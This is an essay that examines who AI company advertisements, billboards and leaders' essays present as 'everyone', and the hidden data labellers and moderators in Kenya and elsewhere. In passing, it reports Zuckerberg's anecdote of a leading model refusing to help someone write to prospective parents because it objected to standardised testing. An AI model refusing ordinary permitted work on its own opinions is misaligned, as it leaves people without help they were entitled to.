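Six months before Meta announced that the future was for everyone, it advertised camera glasses that it makes with the sports brand Oakley. The wearers include skydivers, mountain bikers, the film director Spike Lee, the former American football player Marshawn Lynch and the streamer IShowSpeed. Lee, Lynch and IShowSpeed are all black, so the campaign might look inclusive by race, but the people it features are celebrities and athletes.

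The errands in Meta's launch announcement for Muse are more ordinary, but someone is missing from them too. A user sells a car for a higher price, and the announcement doesn't mention the buyer who has to pay it.

Two other advertisements from the game have settings similar to those of the older films. In Amazon's advertisement for Alexa+, the assistant torments the actor Chris Hemsworth with a garage door and a swimming-pool cover. In the advertisement for Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, a girl looks for her lost dog using AI that searches footage from her neighbours' cameras. Anyone else who walks past those cameras is in the same position as the passers-by in Google's film for Glass.

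In press accounts of the 2026 advertisements from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, nobody drives, nurses, cleans or serves customers for a living. The accounts are short and may omit minor characters, and four companies' advertisements from one evening are a very small sample.

### Billboards and the people who should not be hired

AI companies often address their billboards to one another. In *The commercialization of artificial intelligence brands*, Mashiah (2025) studied AI billboards in New York City and California and found that they stress innovation, efficiency and inevitability, including in people's careers. Mashiah interpreted the messages but did not measure their effect on passers-by. The emphasis on inevitability is still relevant to the roles people see for themselves, because those who believe a change is inevitable have little reason to think they could help decide it.

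Many AI billboards in San Francisco show no people. The Ankler's *SF's AI Billboards Should Terrify Us. Humans Are Already Gone* claims that companies have removed people from all the city's AI billboards, based on photographs a friend took during a drive. Michigan Public's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) gives a less sinister explanation. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, uses slogans such as "Own Your Nines", which refers to the nines in reliability figures like 99.99%. Its head of marketing, Mike Bilodeau, says the slogans mean nothing to many people but "we're selling to engineers".

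Baseten's advertisements suit the engineers who buy its product, but they are on bus shelters, where other people see them too. Angélica Castro, a community health worker, told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that AI in the city "feels like a whole separate world", and that the billboards made her feel like a problem "for being a human". *What San Francisco's AI billboards say about the state of the industry* (2026) surveyed the city's advertisements and similarly concluded that they avoid safety, job loss and people outside the industry.

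Artisan, a start-up that sells an AI sales agent called Ava, addressed job loss directly in its advertising. In October 2024 it began putting up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans", and it later extended the campaign to New York. Other versions promised that Artisan's agents would not complain about work-life balance or come to work hungover, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. The slogan addresses employers, who are the product's users. The billboards mention human sales staff only as people with faults that the product lacks.

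Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, has said the campaign was meant to provoke. Gentler slogans such as "Upskill with AI" had attracted little attention, and he counted on people photographing and sharing the new ones. Artisan had 35 employees and was looking to hire 22 more, some of them in sales. In a May 2026 blog post, Carmichael-Jack wrote that the slogan referred to "a category of work", the tedious part of e-mailing strangers, and not to humans in general.

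That defence would put Artisan close to the "Liberate Workers" videos, in which software does the dull tasks and people keep the rest. But the company's own sales pitch makes the defence hard to accept. GovTech's *Who is behind the 'Stop Hiring Humans' billboards in San Francisco?* reports that Artisan says Ava needs "no human input" and costs 96% less than a person in the same role. A customer saves that money by not employing the person. Whether AI can replace sales staff is a separate question that depends on evidence about jobs.

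Other companies used support for human workers as a selling point. Abby Connect, which provides receptionists who answer calls for other businesses, put "Humanity: Stop firing humans" on bus shelters. Its AI books appointments, but a person still takes the call from somebody with toothache, so receptionists still have a part in the company's future. Juicebox, a recruitment company that uses AI agents, advertised with "Hire more humans", according to Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026).

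Nooks, which sells software to sales teams, was less reassuring. One of its billboards read "AI won't take your job …" and the next "But someone using Nooks will!" This implies that people will still lose their jobs, but to colleagues with better software rather than to machines. Linear, whose product lets designers and engineers work alongside AI agents, adapted Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* so that God's hand reaches towards a cluster of computer cursors. Its chief operating officer, Cristina Cordova, told KQED that humans should be "the source of intent", but also that neither the billboards nor the product is meant for everyone. All of these companies found it useful to promise people a place at work, but their promises are not evidence of how many people will have one.

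### How much of this is true of all advertising

Selective casting in advertising predates AI companies. The Geena Davis Institute's *Inclusive Marketing Faces New Pressure in the Age of AI* cites a 2026 report by the Unstereotype Alliance, a group that promotes inclusive advertising, in which only 3% of tested advertisements featured a disabled person. Dividing that figure by the roughly 15% of the world's people who are disabled gives a representation ratio of 0.2.

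That ratio is rough. The 3% is a share of advertisements, and most advertisements show several people, so disabled people probably make up an even smaller share of everyone on screen. But many disabilities are invisible, so viewers would miss some disabled actors. Either way, an AI company whose advertisement includes no disabled person is typical of advertisers.

Advertisements outside AI show similar problems with race and gender. EMARKETER's *AI-powered analysis finds progress and gaps in ad inclusivity* describes a study of more than a million advertisements from over 100 countries that found some progress but continuing gaps in skin tone and gender. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) draws on over 300,000 images from fashion magazines, film posters and advertisements spanning five decades, and concludes that non-inclusive content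 dominates. The roles people are given also differ by race. Google's marketing site, Think with Google, summarises a study that found Asian characters appeared most often in car advertisements but were about half as likely as others to be driving.

There seems to be no published count of the age, race, occupation or country of the people in AI advertisements, so it is unclear whether they are better or worse than this. Producing one wouldn't be especially difficult. The study should include every advertisement and launch film that the largest AI companies released over several years, so that nobody can pick only the examples that suit their argument. For comparison, it should include advertisements for other products shown to the same audience. The Super Bowl would work well because AI companies and beer companies advertise to the same viewers on the same evening.

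Software could do some of the counting. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) used a face-recognition program to infer gender and race in a collection of advertisement images, sorted by topic. But in *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025), people who tried a tool for counting characters by age and gender had only moderate to low trust in such models. A program that looks for faces would find few in OpenAI's film of hands, and it couldn't distinguish people using the product from people in the background. Two people would have to independently code each character's role, occupation and country, and report how often they agreed. They should also record what the company claims about its audience before they choose a baseline.

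The sample would have to be much larger than 53. Suppose AI advertisements include disabled people exactly as often as other advertisements, at 3%. The chance of finding none in a random sample of 53 is

$$0.97^{53} \approx 0.20$$

so a researcher would have one chance in five of wrongly concluding that AI companies leave disabled people out altogether. Estimating a share that small to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 advertisements, which may be more than the large AI companies have made. Occupation is easier to study, because office professionals are probably common among the users. About 400 users would be enough to estimate their share to within five points.

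## Who "everyone" is in essays by AI company leaders

An essay mentions few enough people that a reader can list them all, whereas a study of the people in advertisements needs a large sample. AI company leaders also make larger claims in essays than in advertisements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described his earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), as a dream of AI raising the quality of life "for everyone". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) of OpenAI set the goal of giving "everyone on Earth" a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The fair baseline for such promises is the world's population.

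### The people in Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg mentions many kinds of people in *The Future is for Everyone*, including imaginary litigants and unspecified "bad actors". The table, based on the text on Meta's website, lists those he shows doing or receiving something specific.

| People | What they do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Declares what superintelligence is for; uses an agent for prototypes, sleep and exercise | Author and user |
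| A daughter who bakes and an eight-year-old daughter who codes, possibly the same child | Bakes from the agent's recipes; makes videos; designs a robot with her father | User |
| Priscilla Chan, Zuckerberg's wife | Set out with him to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century | Author |
| Researchers and engineers at Meta | Design crystals for glasses; build apps | Users |
| Scientists | Work with Biohub's models | Users |
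| Two brothers in a bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice, a kid in a garage | Came up with earlier technologies | Authors, but of the past |
| Somebody writing to prospective parents at a school | Asks an AI model for help and gets a refusal | User |
| Carpenters, electricians and construction workers | Train for free, then build data centres | Workers |
| A school superintendent in Louisiana | Tells Meta that teachers are moving to the district | Recipient |
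| Teachers in the same district | Receive a bonus | Recipients |

The inventors are evidently the Wright brothers and Michael Faraday, and probably one of Apple's founders. Zuckerberg cites them to argue that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone. But the people he shows inventing things with AI today are his own family, the staff of a very large company, and scientists using models from an organisation he helped start. The only user with no apparent connection to him is the letter writer, who appears because "one leading model" objected to standardised testing and wouldn't help. Zuckerberg names no poor country in the essay.

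Illingworth (2026), in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*, counted 37 uses of "everyone", including the title, and no citations in Zuckerberg's 6,527-word essay. PPC Land counted 34, probably because it left out three uses of "everyone's". In about two-thirds of the 37, everyone has, gets or gains access to a tool, as in the promise that everyone will have a tutor. Zuckerberg therefore presents everyone as a user, which is a more active role than waiting for a benefit. He also rejects the idea that a small group of experts should decide what is best for humanity.

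But directing an agent is different from deciding which agents exist. Zuckerberg gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Users influence the company by choosing whether to adopt its agents. He expects this to be enough, because people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests. That is plausible for harms that users can notice, such as a wrongly booked flight. It offers less protection to people affected by someone else's agent, because they can't stop using an agent that isn't theirs.

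The essay is also inconsistent about whose values the technology should follow. Zuckerberg says an agent should share its user's goals and values, not the company's, because humanity "is not a monoculture". But in the section on American leadership, he wants the leading systems to "encode our values", meaning those of the United States and its allies. The two positions are compatible if the encoded value is just respect for individual choice, and he comes close to saying so when he writes of AI that "encodes individual empowerment". Even then, someone abroad who thinks family or religious community should come before individual choice would receive a product built on the opposite view.

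Advertisers don't appear in Zuckerberg's essay, although they pay for most of what Meta does. PPC Land found no use of the words "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram" in it and noted that Meta's advertising brings in $59.36 billion a quarter. The omission is a reason for concern because advertisers might want an agent to buy something its user doesn't need. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called the promised future "primarily good for Meta", which is a weaker objection by itself because a product can be good for both its maker and its users.

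Illingworth adds that Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads since December 2025, except in places such as the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, an exemption Illingworth attributes mostly to European data-protection law. Zuckerberg now promises a fully private mode for agents. Until Meta delivers it, how much privacy "everyone" has will depend partly on where they live.

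### Scientists, swimmers and people with medical bills

In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay from September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a bolder promise than Zuckerberg's, that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". Taken literally, this means the worst-off person in the future could live better than the most fortunate person today. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* lists more modest benefits from the same essay, including personal assistants, customised education and help with healthcare.

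Altman also warned that AI could become "mostly a tool for rich people", and used this as a reason to build more infrastructure. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he argued that AI needs a lot of energy and chips, and that if computing power stays scarce, there could be wars over it and the rich could end up with the technology. The artist Ben Grosser's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) removes most of the words from Altman's essay but keeps the phrase about rich people, which then looks like a confession.

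Altman (2026) made a similar argument that April in *Our principles*, where he wrote that OpenAI is buying huge amounts of computing power and building data centres around the world because it believes in "universal prosperity". In both essays, people who couldn't afford scarce AI are a reason for companies to build more of it. The economics may well be right, because scarcity does favour people who can pay, but one would also expect a company that is building data centres to reach this conclusion.

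Nearly 600,000 people have read *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's 2025 essay, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). In the essay, the people AI has already helped are scientists, who say they are two or three times as productive, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the Gentle Singularity* (2025). Everyone else can expect a fairly familiar life. Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes, a passage that Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* mocks.

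Almost anyone could be that swimmer, rich or poor, so the picture is more inclusive than the offices in Microsoft's films. But Altman uses it to suggest that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the ways that matter most, which mainly reassures people whose lives are already good, since a family without clean water needs the decade to be very different. Altman predicts enormous improvements elsewhere in the essay. He also writes that "we'll all get better stuff", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, a vague promise that includes everyone.

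OpenAI's June 2026 essay is more concrete. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagine AI helping someone to understand a medical bill, learn a skill, start a small business, care for an ageing parent or make a legal or financial decision. People on ordinary incomes face most of these problems. The examples still lean towards the United States, where medical bills are a common worry, and the essay opens in a rural American town that is getting electricity.

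OpenAI's April and June essays both say that AI's benefits will not necessarily spread by themselves. After describing what AI could do for people, Altman and Pachocki write that this future "will not happen automatically", because a transformative technology can concentrate power as well as spread it. In *Our principles*, Altman says a good outcome "is not guaranteed" and promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He also wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and "not just" by AI laboratories.

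This goes further than Zuckerberg does, because people outside the companies would help shape AI as well as use it. However, Altman doesn't specify a process for this. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI changes its principles, but this would inform the public of the decision without involving it. In June, Altman and Pachocki come closer to describing a process when they propose an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. Its members would presumably be governments, but they don't specify which ones.

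### Four rhetorical moves in two essays

Barkett offers the most detailed argument that such essays leave the public out of the decisions. Barkett compared *The Intelligence Age*, at about 1,000 words, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, at about 10,000, using *critical discourse analysis*. This is a form of close reading that relates a text's wording to the position of the institution behind it. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, so Barkett reasoned that anything they had in common might come from running the same kind of company, not from their personalities. Barkett found four shared moves:

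- *Self-exemption* is disowning the role of prophet and then playing it. Amodei says he dislikes grandiose talk from AI company leaders, then predicts cures for most diseases.
- *Teleological naturalization* is presenting choices by particular companies as the next step in history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- *Qualified acknowledgment* is conceding a risk and then absorbing it into an optimistic story. Altman answers the worry about jobs by pointing out that nobody wishes they were a lamplighter.
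- *Implicit indispensability* is making the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business with investors and competitors.

The second move changes who gets credit for inventing AI. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, Altman writes that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that could learn from any data. This wording credits everyone, including people who have never heard of AI, and leaves out the companies that chose to build it. Barkett argues that this makes it hard for readers to see AI development as a set of decisions that someone could have made differently.

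Barkett's main argument about roles is that the most prominent beneficiaries in both essays have no part in defining what AI should be for or which risks are acceptable. These beneficiaries are people in the developing world who suffer from disease, poverty and authoritarian government, and the essays' humanitarian case for AI rests on helping them.

The evidence for this is much stronger in Amodei's essay than in Altman's. Barkett cites Altman's wish to put AI "into the hands of as many people as possible", but that phrase doesn't mention poverty or any country, and it describes people as users rather than passive recipients.

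The study also relies on one person's reading and has no data on audiences. A second reader might have caught small errors. For example, Barkett says Anthropic's name appears twice in Amodei's essay, but it appears at least four times. Four mentions in 10,000 words still support the point that Amodei keeps his company in the background.

A bigger problem is that both essays are by AI company leaders, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of running an AI company from the effect of writing an optimistic essay about technology. Barkett grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. It would help to compare the two essays with those of enthusiasts who don't run companies, such as academics. If the enthusiasts also said they were not making prophecies and then made them, exempting oneself in this way would be common to the genre.

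Barkett proposes Meta as another company to study, and Zuckerberg's essay matches the pattern only partly. He says the "arc of human civilization" has bent towards giving people more power, which is teleological naturalization. He also concedes that adapting to new work will be challenging, then offers a superintelligent agent as the remedy. But he explicitly presents Meta as indispensable, calling it the company "primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone" and warning that if most other laboratories lead, institutions will gain power over individuals. He also lists the policies he wants from the government. Readers may find this easier to contest than Amodei's approach because they can see what the company is asking for.

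### Amodei's section on poor countries

Amodei devotes one of the five main sections of *Machines of Loving Grace* to economic development and poverty. He begins it by asking whether everyone will have access to the technologies he has described. He writes that if AI improves life in rich countries while doing little for poor ones, "we should view that as a terrible moral failure". None of the other leaders' essays discussed here covers the exclusion of poor countries at such length.

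Amodei is also less confident about this part of his vision than about inventing new technologies. He argues that more intelligence helps directly with invention, but that an economy also depends on institutions and on what people are willing to do. Corruption and poverty cause each other, and a clever plan doesn't remove either. He calls his growth target "a dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default. He expects that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

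These caveats count against Barkett's claim that the concessions carry no weight. Barkett sensibly proposes that a real hedge, unlike a rhetorical one, narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's doubts do narrow his forecast in this section. He is optimistic about delivering medicine to poor countries but only "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth there.

Barkett's point about authorship is better supported. Amodei says that "AI companies and developed world policymakers" must ensure that poor countries aren't left out, and he also calls for philanthropy and political advocacy. When he imagines AI systems doing the work of finance ministers and central bankers, he asks how to get governments in the developing world to adopt them while respecting self-determination. He describes the citizens of those countries as people who may need convincing to take effective treatments. These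 governments and citizens have real power to accept or refuse proposals, but others make the proposals. A finance ministry would be an author if it commissioned its own system and set the terms, but none in the section does.

In two of Amodei's examples, by contrast, people pursue goals of their own. He credits the rapid growth of several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century to human planners, people in poorer countries who designed their own future by choosing policies such as export-led growth. In the section on government, he discusses Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and imagines an AI with Popović's skills in every dissident's pocket. The dissidents would be using AI for a demanding purpose of their own.

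Amodei calls himself "an informed amateur" in development economics, and he thanks seven reviewers by name, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, as well as many people at Anthropic. He thinks a group of experts in biology, economics, international relations and other fields should write a better version of the essay. People from poor countries could join such a group as experts, but he doesn't suggest that having to live with the results is a reason to include someone. He does accept that his vision contains "values and political choices that not everyone will agree with".

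### People who say no

Some people may not want what the companies are offering. Amodei calls their refusal of AI's benefits "the opt-out problem" and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement and to Luddites. He worries about a feedback loop in which those "least able to make good decisions" might refuse the technology that would improve their decisions, fall further behind and eventually form a "dystopian underclass".

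Amodei considers it unethical to coerce people, so he proposes improving their understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI. He expects the problem to fade, because most people who complain about a new technology end up using it.

For some technologies this is a reasonable way to think. Parents who refuse a safe and effective vaccine because of a false rumour have made a mistake that may harm their child. Offering them better information is humane, and ignoring their refusal would be a strange way to respect their choice. The loop Amodei describes is also possible. If an AI adviser did improve people's judgement, those who most needed it might be the least likely to see why.

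But the argument assumes that the product works and that the person refusing it has misunderstood. The opt-out passage leaves out people who refuse for good reasons. Suppose a smallholder turns down a free AI adviser because the company that runs it also sells data to the local moneylender. A science lesson wouldn't change her mind, nor should it. Other people might refuse because a tool works poorly in their language, or because their employer would use it to watch them.

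Evidence on AI tutoring, which Zuckerberg promises to everyone, shows that refusing it can be the better choice. Illingworth describes an experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tried two AI maths tutors with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints written by teachers. While students had the tutors, their marks rose by 48% with the first and 127% with the second. In a test after the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary version scored on average 17% worse than those who had never had AI.

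Illingworth also cites a Harvard study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in which physics undergraduates learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. Refusing that kind of tutor could have been a mistake. Zuckerberg doesn't say which kind Meta is building, so a parent can't tell from the essay whether to accept it.

People who refuse a technology can also tell a company something it needs to know. By April 2019, Zuckerberg's philanthropy had put $99 million into Summit Learning, a personalised learning platform. Students in Brooklyn walked out over it, and by the 2018–19 school year a quarter of the schools that had adopted it had dropped it. Illingworth reports that the programme closed in 2023 after struggling to show the gains it had promised. Anyone who treated the walkout as an opt-out problem would have tried to correct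 the students' supposed misunderstanding.

Amodei is similarly impatient with some collective refusals of technology. He gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that regulation or "misplaced fears" have held back. A country that votes against nuclear power may be wrong about the risks, but its citizens are deciding what their future contains.

### Who gets a say in the autumn essays

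Amodei gives the public a larger part in his later writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he calls for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Two years earlier, he discussed public resistance mainly as an obstacle.

Amodei's three-step plan gives specific tasks to a smaller group. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. To explain why the benefits matter, Amodei describes his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer. Both stories could happen to anyone, but his father's assumes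 a patient who would have received the cure, and many people die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can already cure.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks who should set the pace, and whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. The proposal may still be sincere, but Amodei has a large stake in how others carry it out.

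By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and of "the societies that govern it". Laws would give voters some influence through their representatives, more than a company's voluntary commitments give them. Poverty reduction, which had its own section in 2024, is one item in a list of benefits in the opening paragraph. This isn't evidence that Amodei has lost interest, because the subject is less relevant to an essay about safety legislation.

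OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and look at its development from commercial, national and human perspectives. Altman's accompanying post, quoted in Landymore's (2026) *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. "People" in this argument means humans as opposed to machines, so people could remain in control in that sense even if a few hundred of them made all the decisions. OpenAI addresses that possibility in *Introducing AI Futures*, which rejects a world in which one company or oligopoly controls the economy or "the basic architecture of human society".

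Altman has since come close to making Barkett's criticism himself. In a podcast interview released on December 6, 2026, he said the AI industry had in effect been offering people material abundance in return for their freedom, agency and ability to shape the future, which sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he called this both a wrong direction for the industry and a failure of communication.

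In the same interview, Altman said companies should not make some decisions alone. AI may soon find serious weaknesses in the encryption that protects data, and he said governments should decide the order of research, the rules for testing new systems, and who learns what and when. That would give American voters some indirect influence over OpenAI, but most of the people to whom the company has promised a personal AGI live in other countries and cannot vote in American elections.

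## The people who label data, moderate content and live beside data centres

The only people Zuckerberg's essay shows doing the labour that lets others use AI are carpenters, electricians and construction workers. It does not mention the data workers who write example answers, rate a model's replies, label pictures and remove violent material.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes this labour as a cycle. Workers collect and clean text, images and sound, then label them, for instance by outlining objects that a self-driving car must detect. Once a company has trained its model, other workers check the output. The company needs workers again whenever the model gets worse or has to handle unfamiliar material, so the work continues after the product goes on sale.

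Nobody has a reliable count of these workers. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million. But that figure covers all online gig work, including programming and design, so the number who work on AI data must be much smaller.

### Writing and rating answers

Many of the people who write and correct answers for chatbots find the work through online platforms, which call them "AI tutors" or "AI trainers". Some have graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature. For Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), journalists collected more than 5,770 job postings that one platform, Mindrift, published between March 16 and July 19, 2025. The postings covered 62 countries. A tenth of the postings were for the United States, and South Africa had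 the third-largest share.

The advertisements don't mention that Mindrift promises no work. The company calls the jobs "gigs" and pays workers for each task they complete accurately. A South African worker whom the journalists call Tasneem spends much of her day waiting and refreshing her screen. When Mindrift announced one project, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show their interest, and the slower ones missed out. In July 2025 Mindrift celebrated reaching 10,000 members in its online community, which Tasneem took as bad news because there were far too few tasks for them all. A Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for her first task. Mindrift later blocked her account with about $140 in it.

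Experts the journalists interviewed think platforms advertise so heavily to impress investors and large clients with the size of their workforce. The postings can't establish that motive. They contained only 238 different job titles, or about 24 postings per title, which fits Mindrift's explanation that it lists each role in many regions. However, three slightly different titles had identical descriptions of the same English-editing job, and duplicates like that make demand look larger than it is. Mindrift also says it needs a large pool of workers because most work only a few hours a week. Such a pool is useful to a client who wants 50 cybersecurity experts at short notice, but the experts aren't paid while they wait.

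The new job titles for specialists may exaggerate how much data work has changed. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has studied data workers for over ten years, says companies were already hiring people with doctorates to train simple image-recognition systems. The search for specialists could mean that the work is becoming better paid, since Mindrift says its rates depend partly on expertise. But the rates also depend on the local cost of living, so a physicist in Nairobi may earn less than one in Berlin for correcting the same answer. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan who has worked for more than 20 such companies, told the journalists that somebody with a PhD who does annotation gets "paid like everybody else".

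Working conditions are poor on the platforms researchers have examined. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project, surveyed more than 700 workers and assessed 15 platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. According to Du and Okolo, none of the platforms did better than the "bare minimum".

### Labelling and filtering in Nairobi

Other data workers are employees who work in an office. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large centre in Nairobi, employed people to label images and videos and review recorded conversations, partly for Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses (Techweez, 2026). In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa that they had watched footage of people using the toilet and having sex. Kenya's data protection office then confirmed that it was investigating the glasses on its own initiative (HapaKenya, 2026).

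If the Sama workers' account is right, people in Nairobi have been seeing what Meta's customers saw while wearing its glasses, much as the audience of Google's film for Glass saw what the wearer saw. No advertisement for Meta's glasses prepares buyers for this.

About two months after the reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama announced that it would make 1,108 people redundant, and *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026) reported that they had six days' notice. The timing looks like retaliation but doesn't prove it. Meta said that Sama didn't "meet our standards" (quoted in The Slop), and Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the client, according to TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*. Most of these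 jobs depended on Meta, with which the workers had no contract.

Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta until March 2023. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, says he earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing material that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advertisement did not warn him about it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* records that Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta declined to comment directly but had previously said that it took its responsibility to moderators seriously.

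Whether $2.20 an hour is low depends on what it is compared with. In a separate complaint, 185 former moderators say that people doing similar work in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour, according to Business Today. That is eight or nine times as much, and differences in living costs would not explain the whole gap. The pay might look reasonable next to other jobs open to the same person in Nairobi. Moderators elsewhere report similar or worse terms. Du and Okolo mention workers in Colombia who screened material for TikTok through a contractor for as little as $10 a day.

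The harm from this work is harder to measure than the pay. A 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya by Equidem, a labour rights organisation, recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including depression, panic attacks and substance dependence. One person can account for several incidents, and the survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't give a rate of illness. Still, watching footage of murders as part of a job plausibly makes people ill, and GIZ found very little specialist care for those affected.

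### Sama's argument about poverty

Sama calls its approach *impact sourcing*, which means giving outsourced digital work to people who would otherwise struggle to find a formal job. It argues that a regular wage lifts these workers and their families out of poverty. The argument deserves a fair test, which means comparing people who got such a job with similar people who didn't.

The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial of Sama's programme in Nairobi. They found gains in employment and earnings for people offered both training and a job referral. This is better evidence than either side of the dispute usually offers, but it concerns only income and employment. It doesn't cover the effects of filtering violent material, which can leave moderators with lasting trauma even if they earn more than before.

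The argument that this work offers a route out of poverty also fits some workers better than others. Kinyua left a job as a school administrator to label data because she wanted to be "a woman in tech". *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Sama moderator who had taught science to university students. More than 1,000 people lost their wages within about a week in the 2026 redundancies, which suggests that the route can be short-lived when it depends on one client.

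### How a demonstration hides them

A demonstration can leave out data workers without any trickery. Suppose the woman in the invented advertisement for smart glasses looks at a vegetable and the glasses name it correctly. Months earlier, someone labelled thousands of pictures of vegetables and someone else rated sample menus. After filming, another worker might review the recording. None of this work happens in her kitchen during the thirty seconds shown, whereas the courier appears only because the groceries have to arrive while the camera is running.

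Subcontracting keeps the same people out of publicity about the company itself. When a technology company describes its staff, it means its own employees, but a labeller in Nairobi may work for a supplier or a supplier's subsidiary. Du and Okolo cite an investigation which found that Kenyans labelling data for a platform called Remotasks didn't know it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to the big technology companies. Those workers could hardly have told the public whose AI they were training. Others know but can't speak freely because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

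It would be unfair to treat every omission of workers as concealment. Car advertisements don't show the people who stitch the seats, but viewers still know that people build cars. Viewers of AI advertisements might well assume that no people are involved, because AI is sold on the promise that a machine does the work. Casilli describes the industry's habit as "hype the intelligence, hide the humans".

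### Unions and lawsuits

Data workers have become more visible since 2022, mostly through their own efforts. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed a union in Kenya, the first of its kind in Africa. Kinyua and other Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 to press for clear contracts, fair pay and a say in decisions. In June 2026 a Kenyan court confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* reports that the country's trade union federation welcomed the ruling.

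The lawsuits have moved slowly. Motaung sued in May 2022, and another 43 moderators followed in March 2023. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) recounts their argument that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ them. According to Zeale, a judge decided in April 2023 that the court could hear the case, and settlement talks collapsed later that year.

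The court postponed a ruling due in February 2026. In April, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported a decision in favour of 187 former moderators, but the dispute continued. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a new case in August for about $28 million, which also covers footage from the glasses. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that by November The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing companies.

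Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered in Ethiopia after Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan, is suing Meta in Kenya over the spread of hateful content. The High Court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when he filed it. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

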